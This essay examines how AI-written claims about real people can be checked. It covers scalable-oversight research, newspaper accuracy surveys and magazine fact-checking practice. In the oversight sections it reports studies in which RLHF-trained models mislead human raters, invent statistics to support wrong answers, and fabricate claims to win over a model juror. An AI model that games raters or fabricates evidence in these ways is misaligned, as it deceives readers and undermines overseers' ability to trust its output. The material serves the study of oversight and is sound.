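# Checking AI-written claims with the people they describe

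## Who is able to check a claim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many texts about real people, including news summaries, medical notes and short profiles. Readers can check some claims in these texts against general knowledge or public records. Only the person described can confirm others, such as what she told her doctor or why she closed a business. Some magazines call the person to check such claims, and credit-reporting law gives consumers the right to dispute information in their files. The same problem arises in supervising AI, because developers train and test models partly on the judgments of readers who may be unable to tell whether the output is true.

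Suppose a model writes the following for a neighbourhood newsletter. Neither the shop nor its owner exists.

> Rosa Lindqvist registered Lindqvist Hardware in 2011 and has run it from Mill Street since. She stocks copper pipe, which does not rust, next to steel fittings that do. In 2019 the city fined the shop $400 for blocking the pavement. She nearly closed the shop for good in the winter of 2020, but kept going because she had promised her late father she would. "I never wanted to be anybody's boss," she says.

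The paragraph takes a few seconds to read and its claims need quite different people to check them.

| Claim | Who can check it | What they would use |
|---|---|---|
| Copper does not rust | Any informed reader | General knowledge |
| Lindqvist registered the business in 2011 | Anyone who looks it up | The company register |
| The city fined the shop in 2019 | Anyone who looks it up | Municipal records |
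| The shop nearly closed in 2020 | Lindqvist, perhaps her accountant | Private accounts, memory |
| She had made a promise to her father | Lindqvist | Memory |
| She spoke the quoted words | Lindqvist, and an interviewer if there was one | Memory, or a recording |

A reader can't tell from the wording whether a sentence belongs in the top or bottom half of the table. For example, the sentence about the promise is as specific and calm in tone as the one about copper.

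### Subjects, sources and readers

A *subject* is a person or organisation that a claim is about, whether or not they supplied any of the information. A *source* is someone who gave information to the writer. The media scholar David Pritchard made this distinction for newspapers in 2000. He described a news subject as someone named in a story, who may never have spoken to the reporter, and a news source as someone who helped the reporter, who may go unnamed. The two groups overlap, since many people in the news also gave an interview. In the newsletter, if the model worked from the company register and a neighbour's recollections, the neighbour is only a source and Lindqvist is only a subject. The city is also a subject, because the paragraph asserts that it issued a fine.

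The *reader* is whoever receives a claim and decides whether to rely on it. Readers include the newsletter's subscribers and the people AI companies pay to grade a model's answers.

*Ground truth* is the fact that makes a claim true or false. The term came into machine learning from remote sensing, where it meant measurements taken on the earth's surface to calibrate an instrument overhead. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) represents ground truth as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to every statement under review. It assumes that neither the model nor the person reviewing its claim can look up the function's value, so the reviewer has to find it some other way.

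Only someone with *private knowledge* can check the claims in the lower half of the table. Private knowledge means facts that one person or a few people know and that are absent from any record the reader or the model can consult. A subject's account may still be inaccurate. Lindqvist may misremember the winter of 2020, and she has an obvious reason to play down the fine.

A *fabrication*, or hallucination, is a specific statement that a model produces with no basis in any source. Fabrication and falsehood are separate faults, so if no interview took place, the quotation is a fabrication even if it happens to match something Lindqvist once said to a customer.

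### How people supervise AI systems

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People grade or compare a sample of the model's outputs, and the developer fits a second program, called a reward model, to predict those grades. The developer then adjusts the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, what a rater with limited time approves, and what the reward model scores highly. Training acts only on the reward model's score, so if a rater cannot tell a true statement from a plausible one, that weakness passes to the reward model and then to the language model.

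Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. These methods were difficult to study at first because an experimenter who cannot check the work either has no way to score the result. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called *sandwiching* in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. At the end, the experts mark how well the participants did.

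Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys in place of live experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. On the exam questions, participants scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at its best setting, and participants who could chat with the model scored 75%. A published estimate for experts was 90%. The corresponding figures for the stories were 49%, 67%, 77% and 94%. Each task had only four participants and 100 questions per condition, after the researchers left out one unusually strong participant from each group.

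The result encouraged people working on oversight, since an unreliable assistant had still made its users more accurate. But Bowman and colleagues also found that participants sometimes accepted false statements that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew little about the topic and had few ways to check. The experimenters could see these mistakes only because they had the answer key. For the paragraph about the hardware shop, half of the answers would have to come from Rosa Lindqvist.

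### The capability gap and the access gap

An overseer can be unable to judge a claim for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is a *capability gap*, where the overseer has the evidence but lacks the skill or time to judge it. The other is an *access gap*, where the overseer could judge the evidence but does not have it.

More training, more time or a better AI assistant will narrow a capability gap but not an access gap, which gives a simple way to tell them apart. Both tasks in the sandwiching experiment mainly involved capability gaps, because the story was on the participant's screen and a reader with no time limit would have found the answer in it. Judging whether Lindqvist made her father a promise takes no skill, but it requires asking her. A stronger AI model doesn't help by itself, because it has no more access to her memory than a weaker one.

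The two gaps can also occur together. A reader who wanted to know whether the shop nearly failed would have to obtain its accounts and then understand them.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is a theoretical study of the access gap. It models human feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened, and proves that training on such feedback can produce deceptive behaviour, which the evaluator rewards out of a false belief that one course of events was better than another. The proofs assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the system's own actions. The paper mentions but does not analyse a harder case, in which an AI system manages someone's money and assures them that the money is growing when it is not. AI-written text about a person resembles this harder case, because the text is often the reader's only view of the facts.

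### Where the missing fact is

An access gap means that the reader lacks a fact, and the right response depends on where the fact can be found.

Sometimes the model has the information needed to check a claim. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a robot or software agent that has inspected a situation its supervisor cannot directly assess. Only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the supervisor knows what she wants. In such cases the supervisor has to get the information from the agent, and most research on oversight protocols, including debate between two models, addresses some form of this task. Participants in the 2022 experiment developed their own tactics. They asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself, and they asked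 it for a passage from the story that contained the answer.

Asking for a passage works because the reader can then settle the claim by comparing the model's words with the page, without having to trust the model. Zhang and colleagues explain this more exactly with the example of a conference organiser checking a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with fixed records, the probability of catching a faulty schedule is at least 1/*J*, whatever argument the model produces. Further checks add to the evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the total passes a threshold set in advance. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Asking the model to clarify may guide later checks, but it adds no evidence.

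By that standard, a reader cannot check the promise to Lindqvist's father. The model has no information about it, and no register lists it. If the reader asks for more detail, the model may supply the father's first name and the hospital ward, but it could do this as easily for a false story as for a true one. Consistency across repeated conversations shows at most that the model tends to produce the same story. When only a third party knows whether a claim is true, someone has to ask that person, as researchers have done with newspaper stories.

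Who can check a sentence depends on how it was produced. If the model summarised a recorded interview, the recording shows whether Lindqvist said the quoted words. If the developer or publisher deleted the recording, or there never was one, only she and anyone else who was in the room can check. A newsletter subscriber cannot tell from the quotation which case applies.

### Why fluent text is no evidence

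Readers do treat detail and polish as signs of truth, and with human writers they may have had some reason to. A reporter who described a promise to a dying father had usually asked somebody about it, and risked a career by inventing it. Probability theory makes the point precise. On reading a fluent sentence, a reader should multiply the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(fluent sentence | claim is true) ÷ P(fluent sentence | claim is false)

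A language model generates likely continuations of a text, and it can write an equally smooth sentence whether a claim is true or false. A smooth sentence is then about as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so reading it should not make the reader more confident in the claim.

Training on human approval could make this worse if it teaches a model to produce whatever wins approval. Wen and colleagues tested this on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, gave them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and asked whether the model's output was correct. After this training (RLHF), the raters approved more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely changed. On the reading questions, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, or 47% and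 70% with a different reward model. For programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) weaken the reading-comprehension half of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They went through the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. The model in training was given a story cut so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from it. When they reran the original set-up, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. With the full story and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose without a rise in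 correctness. That pattern was also absent when they put the cuts back but kept the newer model and its prompt, so the cuts alone do not explain it. They tested one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters.

Their critique weakens the 2024 paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it arguably makes the experiment more relevant to private facts. The scorer had no access to the truth and the model seldom did, so training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. A rater grading a profile of a stranger is in much the same position as the scorer.

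Newer studies with human participants found similar but less dramatic results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models. In one experiment, a reward model chose each reply from at least a dozen candidates by predicting which would change beliefs most. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The number of checkable claims had the largest effect on persuasion. Telling a model to fabricate made it less accurate and no more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making more claims.

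In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to competitive science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
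| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper describes one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. This slightly overstates the results, since acceptance of correct answers rose far more than acceptance of wrong ones. The four-point rise for wrong answers could also be chance, because each group had 25 people and each person saw four wrong answers. Showing arguments for both sides worked best, but these participants faced a capability gap and could see the whole problem. A model asked to argue against Lindqvist's promise would have to invent its reasons.

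In the most recent measurement, from October 2026, another model takes the reader's place. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's historical Old Bailey court records, and rewarded them almost entirely for shifting a model juror towards conviction. Against a juror that began sceptical, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six within 100 training steps. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked about them. Extra training made them almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics as before. Penalising such tactics directly cut them by more than half, but reduced distortions of fact less than coercion.

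Both the count of fabrications and the penalty relied on a judge model comparing the prosecutor's claims with a fixed list of evidence for each trial. A developer who wanted to do the same for profiles of living people would need a similar list for each person, and only that person could supply the private facts.

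## Newspapers that asked the people in their stories to find the errors

Since 1936, researchers have been asking people to check what newspapers print about them. That year Mitchell Charnley, a journalism lecturer at the University of Minnesota, published a study of how accurate the local papers were. He had no record of the correct facts, so he sent the stories to the people in them to check. Others repeated his survey over the next seven decades, and Scott Maier of the University of Oregon later checked how many of the errors the newspapers had corrected.

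These studies let us compare two ways of hearing from the people in a text. In a *solicited check*, someone shows a subject a claim and asks whether it is right. In a *volunteered complaint*, a subject notices an error and reports it without being asked. When researchers asked, subjects found factual errors in about half of the stories, but only about one in ten of those who found an error had told the newspaper.

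### Charnley's method

Charnley's procedure was simple enough for others to copy:

1. He clipped 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis daily papers.
2. He posted each item, with a short questionnaire, to a person named in it.
3. The person counted the errors and sorted them by type. Palmer (2013), in *In the Funhouse Mirror*, lists the options as mechanical errors such as misprints, writer's errors such as wrong names, ages or addresses, and "errors of meaning" such as overemphasis.
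4. Charnley worked out how many of the returned stories had at least one error. He had 591 to go on, and the answer was 46%.

This research calls the people who answer "news sources". They were usually subjects as well, because the stories named or quoted them.

Later surveys gave similar results. In a review of the research, the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces Maier's table comparing eight American surveys. The share of stories with an error ranges from 41% in a 1965 study of Oklahoma weeklies to 61% in Maier's own survey, published in 2005.

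Maier's survey was by far the largest. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes how his team collected the stories. They clipped every locally written, bylined story from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400 from each market, leaving out sport, reviews and opinion. In each story they picked the first person who had witnessed or taken part in the events. They wrote to nobody until the sample was complete, so that reporters would not find out that someone was checking their work. Of the 4,800 people they wrote to, 3,287 replied.

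Because the researchers asked only one person about each story, they could easily miss errors about anyone else in it.

### Errors of fact and errors of judgement

In 1967 Fred Berry, who surveyed three Californian dailies, divided the errors into two classes. Objective errors are mistakes of fact, such as a wrong name, date or figure. In a subjective error, every fact may be correct, but the story misleads by what it leaves out or emphasises. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) gives the example of a reporter who mentioned a new school official's race high in the story. The source objected that this made race look more important than the official's qualifications.

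Researchers have disagreed about which errors are objective and which are subjective. Berry counted misquotation as objective and faulty headlines as subjective. Maier counted both as objective. William Tillinghast, a journalism professor at San Jose State University, reclassified misquotation as subjective after looking closely at what people were complaining about.

*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the American survey with five regional newspapers in each country. The table shows its Swiss results beside Maier's American ones. Sources rated the severity of each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

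| Error | US stories | Swiss stories | US severity | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | | | | |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate headline | 14.7% | 26.6% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Spelling mistake | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Wrong location | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
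| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Wrong time | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Wrong address | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Wrong age | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| **Subjective** | | | | |
| Omission of something essential | 27.9% | 34.5% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Distorted quotation | 21.3% | 28.0% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Sensationalism | 18.3% | 21.0% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Misleading number | 12.7% | 14.3% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
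| Understatement | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Misquotation was the objective error that sources reported most often in the American survey, and it came a close second in the Swiss one. A copy editor can check a job title or an address against public records, but a quotation, like Lindqvist's, is hard for anyone but the speaker and the reporter to check.

Sources considered most of the errors small, with an average severity of 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. But Palmer points out that in the American survey, the subjective errors rated most severe, at 4.2, were those people filed under "other", so the questionnaire's categories apparently did not cover what upset people most.

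### Who answered, and how much that matters

In Switzerland, 50% of the people contacted replied, and 60% of those reported a factual error. The American figures were 68% and 48%. In Italy, only 15% replied, and 52% of those reported a factual error. Porlezza and colleagues treat the Italian results as exploratory.

If none of the Americans who ignored the questionnaire would have found an error, the share of all 4,800 stories with errors would be 33%, and if all of them would have, it would be 65%. The same calculation gives a range of 30% to 80% for Switzerland and 8% to 93% for Italy. The extremes are unlikely, but we can learn very little from the Italian replies alone.

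The gap in reported errors between Switzerland and the United States is also hard to interpret, even though it is statistically significant. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may overlook fewer mistakes. The Swiss sources trusted their newspapers more than the American sources did, yet they reported more errors and considered them less serious.

### Why the same survey appears with different numbers

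Maier has published two sets of figures for these results. The 2005 paper reports errors in 61% of stories from 14 newspapers. In a 2009 article for Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, Maier cites 22 newspapers and "over 59 percent".

The two sets of newspapers overlap, and the 2005 paper seems to report on part of a larger project. Newswatch describes that project as covering 22 newspapers in 20 markets, with 400 sources in each market. At that rate, the 2005 paper's 4,800 letters would cover 12 markets, which fits a list of 14 newspapers that includes two from Detroit and two from Philadelphia.

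Maier and his collaborator Philip Meyer reported different percentages because they classified errors differently when they wrote up the data, as Porlezza and colleagues explain in a note. A review in American Journalism Review attributes the 59% to Meyer's book. WNYC, a New York radio station, also reported 59%, but from an earlier survey of a single paper, the *News & Observer* of Raleigh, North Carolina.

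A two-point difference matters little compared with whether a figure includes subjective errors. In the 2005 paper, sources found some type of error in 61% of stories, but an objective error in only 48%. Both percentages are based on the 3,287 stories that came back, out of 4,800 sent.

### What the newspapers corrected

Maier next took ten newspapers and looked for published corrections to the stories that sources had marked as wrong. He used only objective errors. Two of the ten, in Tallahassee and Wichita, are not among the 14 in the 2005 paper, so he must have drawn on the larger project. The magazine Slate reported the main figures:

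| | Number |
|---|---|
| Stories sent to a source | 3,600 |
| Sources who replied | about 2,480 (69%) |
| Stories with at least one factual error | 1,220 |
| Factual errors in those stories | 2,615 |
| Flawed stories whose source had complained to the newspaper | 130 |
| Flawed stories that the newspaper corrected | 23 |
| Corrections after a complaint from the source | 4 |

The *correction rate* is the share of known errors that the publisher corrects, so it depends on who knows about them. The researchers knew of 1,220 flawed stories, of which newspapers corrected 1.9%. In the 130 cases where the source had told the newspaper about the error, the rate was 3.1%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. Yet 58% of American journalists believed that a correction "always" follows when someone discovers an error, according to the European Journalism Observatory's *We Apologize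 for the Error* (2009).

Nineteen of the 23 corrections in the table were to stories whose surveyed source had not complained. The newspaper must have learned of those errors in some other way, perhaps from a reader, another person in the story or its own staff.

It is unclear whether complaining helped. Newspapers corrected 4 of the 130 stories with a complaint (3.1%) and 19 of the 1,090 without one (1.7%). With only 23 corrections in total, four or more would fall among the 130 stories by chance more than one time in five, even if complaints made no difference.

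A corrections column is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a newspaper makes, or how many the people in its stories know about. The number of corrections depends heavily on how hard the newspaper looks for errors. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, when it was publishing a phone number and email address for complaints. Slate's columnist saw the increase as a sign of diligence. Maier gives a similar example from National Public Radio, which adopted a stricter corrections policy in 2008 and then posted corrections for nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years.

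*Beyond compliance* (2026), a study of how European fact-checkers correct their own mistakes, found that more than half of the organisations it analysed had published fewer than ten corrections or none. Here too, an outsider cannot tell whether these organisations make few errors or admit only some of the errors they make.

Sources who were asked to check stories found errors in 1,220 of them, but had complained about only 130 of those. An AI developer who relied on complaints alone might likewise hear about only a small share of the errors people could have pointed out. Part of the difference may come from the questionnaire, because someone who receives a story with a list of possible errors will probably read it more closely than they did when it was published, and may notice a mistake for the first time.

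### Why people stay silent

The most common reason people gave Maier for not contacting the newspaper was that the error was too minor. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Pessimism was reasonable, since 130 complaints led to only four corrections. In 2009 the ombudsman of *The Washington Post* found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them five years old.

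In the late 1990s, David Pritchard, the media scholar who separated news subjects from news sources, interviewed 61 people named in an Indiana newspaper, leaving out public figures. Roughly half were dissatisfied with the story, and 15 blamed the newspaper for the errors, but none of those 15 complained formally. Instead, they talked to friends, family and colleagues to repair any damage there. This usually solved the problem for them, but it did not correct the story for the newspaper's other readers.

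Palmer interviewed 83 people from the New York area and a southwestern city about being in the news. They generally judged a story by whether it did what they had hoped when they spoke to the reporter. One woman, whom Palmer calls Alegra, had lost a baby after an illness during pregnancy and wanted to warn others. The resulting article got the length of her coma wrong by a month and attributed to her the word "nonchalance", which she said she had never used. She did not mind, because the warning had reached the public.

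Others were pleased to be in the paper. A student named in the *New York Post* told his classmates that it had misquoted him, then bought copies for his family on the way home.

The person best placed to correct an error may have a reason to leave it alone. Tim, who ran a tutoring business, told a reporter that the company was doing well and gave figures to prove it. The published story contained several factual errors and made the business seem to be struggling. Tim was disappointed, but he was planning to open a second branch and thought the article might discourage competitors.

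People also change their minds about whether a story is accurate. Norma, a leader in the conservative Tea Party movement, was delighted with a *New York Times* article and bought five copies. Then friends, relatives and strangers wrote to say that it linked her group with white supremacists. She read it again and found it misleading. A researcher who asked her on the first day would have gotten a different answer from one who asked a week later.

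Palmer's interviewees usually cared least about the errors that newspapers are most willing to correct, such as wrong names and dates. They objected more to omissions and to the role a story gave them. An article about men whose gaming was harming their relationships included Ira but did not mention that he reviewed video games for a living. No sentence about him was false, so there was nothing for an ordinary correction to fix.

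Those who did complain tended to have something at stake. One man contacted a newspaper after it wrongly reported that he had linked an arson suspect to the local Democratic Party. He was a Democrat, and he said he would not have complained about a mistake in a vehicle's location. Palmer did not set out to measure how common each reason was, but her interviews suggest that complaints over-represent errors that hurt someone and that the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that a story is true.

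Errors can reduce trust in a newspaper even when nobody complains. Porlezza and colleagues found that the more factual errors people reported, the less credible they considered the story. The correlation was −0.45 in the United States and −0.23 in Switzerland. A correlation of −1 would mean that credibility fell in exact step with the number of errors. The same people supplied both measures, so someone annoyed with a newspaper may have both reported more errors and rated the story less credible.

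### When the reporter disagrees

All of these error rates depend on the people in the stories being right, which Maier's correction study assumed. The European Journalism Observatory (2006) cautioned that sources may be too closely involved to judge accuracy perfectly, which would make the rates somewhat too high.

Tillinghast tested the assumption by asking the reporters. In 1980 he mailed 496 stories from two San Jose newspapers to the main source in each. The sources returned 270 and marked 246 errors. He then asked the stories' 47 reporters about each complaint. *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982) leaves out headlines, which reporters do not usually write, and gives the reporters' verdicts on the other 200 claimed errors.

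| Type of error | Claims | Reporter agreed | Reporter disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 84 | 46% | 54% |
| Subjective (including misquotation) | 116 | 5% | 95% |
| All | 200 | 22% | 78% |

Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources regard as error is a difference of opinion. That seems fair for complaints about omission and emphasis, where there may be no fact to settle them. But there is also reason to doubt the reporters' judgment, because those aged 36 or older accepted 40% of the claims against them, while younger reporters accepted 14%. Unless the two groups faced very different complaints, some reporters were rejecting claims that others would have accepted.

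He also took the results to mean that, even by the reporters' own account, two stories in ten contain a mistake. That is slightly too high. The reporters accepted about 45 errors across 270 stories, so they admitted mistakes in at most one story in six.

The disputes also don't explain why newspapers correct so few errors. If the San Jose reporters were right about every claim they disputed, and only 22% of Maier's 1,220 stories contained an error, about 270 stories would still have needed a correction. Even if all 23 corrections were for those stories, newspapers would have left more than nine in ten uncorrected.

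Tillinghast's companion paper on source control is a better guide to when sources are right. It lists 18 claims of factual error and notes whether the disputed information was about the source or came from the source. At least one of these was true for 11 claims, and reporters accepted 10 of them. The accepted errors included wrong names, a woman described as a councilman, and a loss of $2.5 million printed as $250,000. In the other seven claims, the information was neither about the source nor from the source, and reporters accepted only two, both about misspellings.

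The sample is tiny, and it includes only claims where the source had explained the error and the reporter had responded. Reporters may also have accepted corrections to people's names without checking them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people are likely to be more reliable about their own names, jobs and losses than about the margin of a vote or the number of firefighters in a city budget.

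Quotations and paraphrases caused more trouble, even though the sources had supplied the words. One businessman said he had told the reporter that a beginner could find at least $30 worth of gold in a day, but the article called that the average. The reporter checked his notes and found the word "average" several times. A shopkeeper said that a robber had threatened him with a knife, and that the hammer in the story had come from under the counter. The reporter thought the shopkeeper had been shaken when they spoke and had later forgotten what he said. Memory and notes can both be wrong. A recording would have settled what each man said, but not what happened in the shop.

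Sources can also report too few errors. William Blankenburg found in the late 1960s that people were less critical of a story when they knew the reporter personally.

### Comparing stories with official records

In 1979 Kocher and Shaw proposed comparing a newspaper's account with an official record that the researcher chooses in advance and treats as certain. This method does not rely on sources, so a subject's poor memory or wounded pride cannot affect the result.

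The drawback, as Porlezza and colleagues note, is that most information in a news story has no counterpart in an official record. For the newsletter about Rosa Lindqvist, the method would cover little beyond the registration date and the fine. An error rate based on records applies only to recorded claims. *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019) lists agreement with independent records and agreement with the source's perception as different meanings of accuracy, and a story can be accurate in one sense but not the other.

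An Irish study from 2009 surveyed 134 sources, of whom only 3.4% rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. The researchers also independently checked 54 newspaper items and found errors in 29 (54%). This rate is close to those in the American surveys, which is some evidence that sources do not invent most of their complaints. But the sample was small, and independent checkers may find different errors from those that sources notice.

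No survey since 2020 appears to have repeated Charnley's method with ordinary newspaper stories. Recent polls instead ask readers about accuracy, which measures how suspicious they are. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 42% of American adults often or extremely often come across news they think is inaccurate, and that about half find it difficult to tell what is true.

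## Magazine fact-checking with and without a call to the subject

Surveys like Charnley's reach the people in a story after publication, but some magazines call them beforehand. The American weekly *The New Yorker* has nearly 30 people in its checking department, according to beSpacific's *What's a Fact Anyway*, and they try to speak to everyone an article mentions. The German weekly *Der Spiegel* had a larger department that relied mainly on its archive. In 2018 the magazine found that a star reporter, Claas Relotius, had been inventing scenes, quotations and people for years. The American magazine *Rolling Stone* made calls to check a 2014 article about an alleged rape at a university, but did not call the people most likely to contradict it.

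### How a checker takes an article apart

Peter Canby's *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a lecture he gave in 2002 as head of the fact-checking department, explains the magazine's method. A checker asks the writer how the piece came together and collects the writer's material. The checker then compares the statements in the text with that material and with the department's own sources. Checkers do the same for poems, cartoons and the table of contents.

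Checkers use documents to confirm names, dates and what a report said. If John McPhee relied on a government geological report, the checker reads it to make sure McPhee understood it. When the novelist John le Carré wrote that his father ran for Parliament in 1950, a checker had to confirm the year. New checkers learn not to trust books, because publishers tend not to check them, although endnotes are useful, according to beSpacific's *The History of The New Yorker's Vaunted Fact-Checking Department*.

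The checker calls people about anything that documents can't settle. The department tries to reach every person in a piece, including those who aren't quoted and those who appear in someone else's memoir. "It's their memory, too," Canby said in a talk covered by Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017). For a 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team fighting to retake Mosul, two checkers set out to call all 42 people it mentioned. Some answered during combat and asked the checker to call back later.

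Quotations have a rule of their own, which is that the checker never reads them out. Instead, the checker tells the person the substance of what they said and asks whether it is right. For the paragraph about Rosa Lindqvist's hardware shop, the work might divide like this:

| Text | Where the checker looks | What the checker might ask |
|---|---|---|
| She registered the shop in 2011 | Company register | Nothing, unless the entry is unclear |
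| The city fined the shop $400 | Municipal records, then Lindqvist | Did you have any trouble with the city in 2019? |
| She nearly closed in 2020 | Lindqvist, perhaps her accountant | How close did you come to closing? |
| She had promised her father to keep going | Lindqvist | What made you carry on? |
| "I never wanted to be anybody's boss" | The writer's notes or tape, then Lindqvist | Is it right that you hadn't planned to employ people? |

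An open question such as "What made you carry on?" is a harder test than a leading question. If Lindqvist mentions the promise herself, the checker learns more than if she confirms it when asked.

The check in the last row requires the writer's notes because of a lawsuit. In 1983 Janet Malcolm profiled the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for the magazine, and he sued, accusing her of compressing, rearranging and inventing quotations. A court cleared her of libel in 1994, after the Supreme Court had also ruled in the case. Canby understood the Supreme Court's opinion to make magazines more responsible for quotations. After that opinion, writers had to hand over notes, tapes and transcripts as well as the books, clippings and phone numbers they already provided.

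Canby prefers to use both the notes and a call to the subject, because notes can be wrong. A writer taking notes by hand records only key words and fragments while listening and thinking of the next question. The best remark may come after the writer has put the notebook away, and then it has to be reconstructed from memory. The magazine considered requiring tape recorders but decided that this would restrict writers too much.

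If Lindqvist agrees that she never planned to employ people, the checker knows that the quotation fits her view, but not that she said those words. The only other evidence is the writer's own notes. The method works well against honest mistakes, but it could miss an invented quotation that fits the speaker's views.

A call can also reveal a problem nobody at the magazine has thought of, and it warns people that they are about to appear in print. Canby compares checking to a series of "controlled explosions", because an angry subject does less damage before publication than after.

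Some subjects give the checker very little information. Steve Bannon, then an adviser to President Trump, answered a query with a blank email. The Church of Scientology accepted only written questions, so a checker who spent six months on an article about the church sent 938 of them. The church's representatives arrived with 47 binders, four lawyers and two publicists, and answered many of the questions with only "right" or "wrong". Canby found such answers useless by themselves, but during the day the representatives let slip enough to lead the checkers to other sources.

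### Why newsrooms do not show people the draft

Many newsrooms forbid reporters to show an article to the people in it, for much the same reason that *The New Yorker* does not read quotations aloud to them. Canby says people dislike how they sound in print and will say they meant something else, even if the quotation is exact. His checkers hear this from politicians and business people who regret an interview. The checkers let subjects fix errors but not rewrite their quotations.

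Showing subjects the whole draft would give them more to object to, including the writer's conclusions and what other people said about them. A hostile subject could use the time before publication to instruct lawyers or put pressure on other sources. Even a friendly subject might expect changes that the editor would have to refuse.

The rule can let errors through, because some are visible only in the finished text. *Der Spiegel* opened a 2004 article with the novelist Martin Walser hearing a rumour that he had not won the Nobel Prize. The article said his face turned to marble, and the next paragraph named the winner, Elfriede Jelinek. Walser complained that he had heard about the decision only well after the interview, and that his expression seemed invented. The writer replied that nothing was false, because the opening described Walser's reaction to a rumour that someone else had won,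 and Jelinek's name came later. Walser might have said yes if a checker had asked whether he had heard such a rumour, but he needed to see the two paragraphs together to notice what they implied.

The exchange appears in *Der Spiegel*'s *Der Fall Relotius* (2019), the report of a three-member commission that the magazine set up after the scandal. The commission also describes *Der Spiegel*'s long-standing practice, which *The New Yorker* would reject, of giving people who sit for a formal interview the right to approve the text before it runs. They can use this right to tidy up an unguarded remark, but it also makes it hard for a reporter to invent the conversation. Klaus Brinkbäumer, the former editor-in-chief, told the commission that he should have insisted on approval for Relotius's interview with Traute Lafrenz. He had been surprised to find Lafrenz, who was nearly 100 and lived in the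 United States, commenting on German domestic politics.

### What *Der Spiegel*'s checkers compared

Relotius wrote or contributed to about 60 texts for *Der Spiegel* and its website and won some 40 awards. About 50 of the roughly 80 people in the magazine's documentation department checked articles. They used a database that grows by 60,000 articles and official documents every week, according to Digiday. The department made 1,153 corrections in a single issue, according to a 2008 University of Hamburg paper.

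The department was therefore good at finding errors that an archive could reveal. Relotius wrote features, and much of what he invented had never been in an archive. Der Spiegel's commission found several reasons why nobody went beyond it:

- Specialists in each subject checked most of the magazine, but one man had checked the features section since 2001, with a half-time assistant, wherever in the world a story took place.
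- The rules for features were softer than for news. Descriptions of places and social settings needed only limited verification.
- When a colleague warned the checker about Relotius, he answered that beyond normal verification he had to believe the author.
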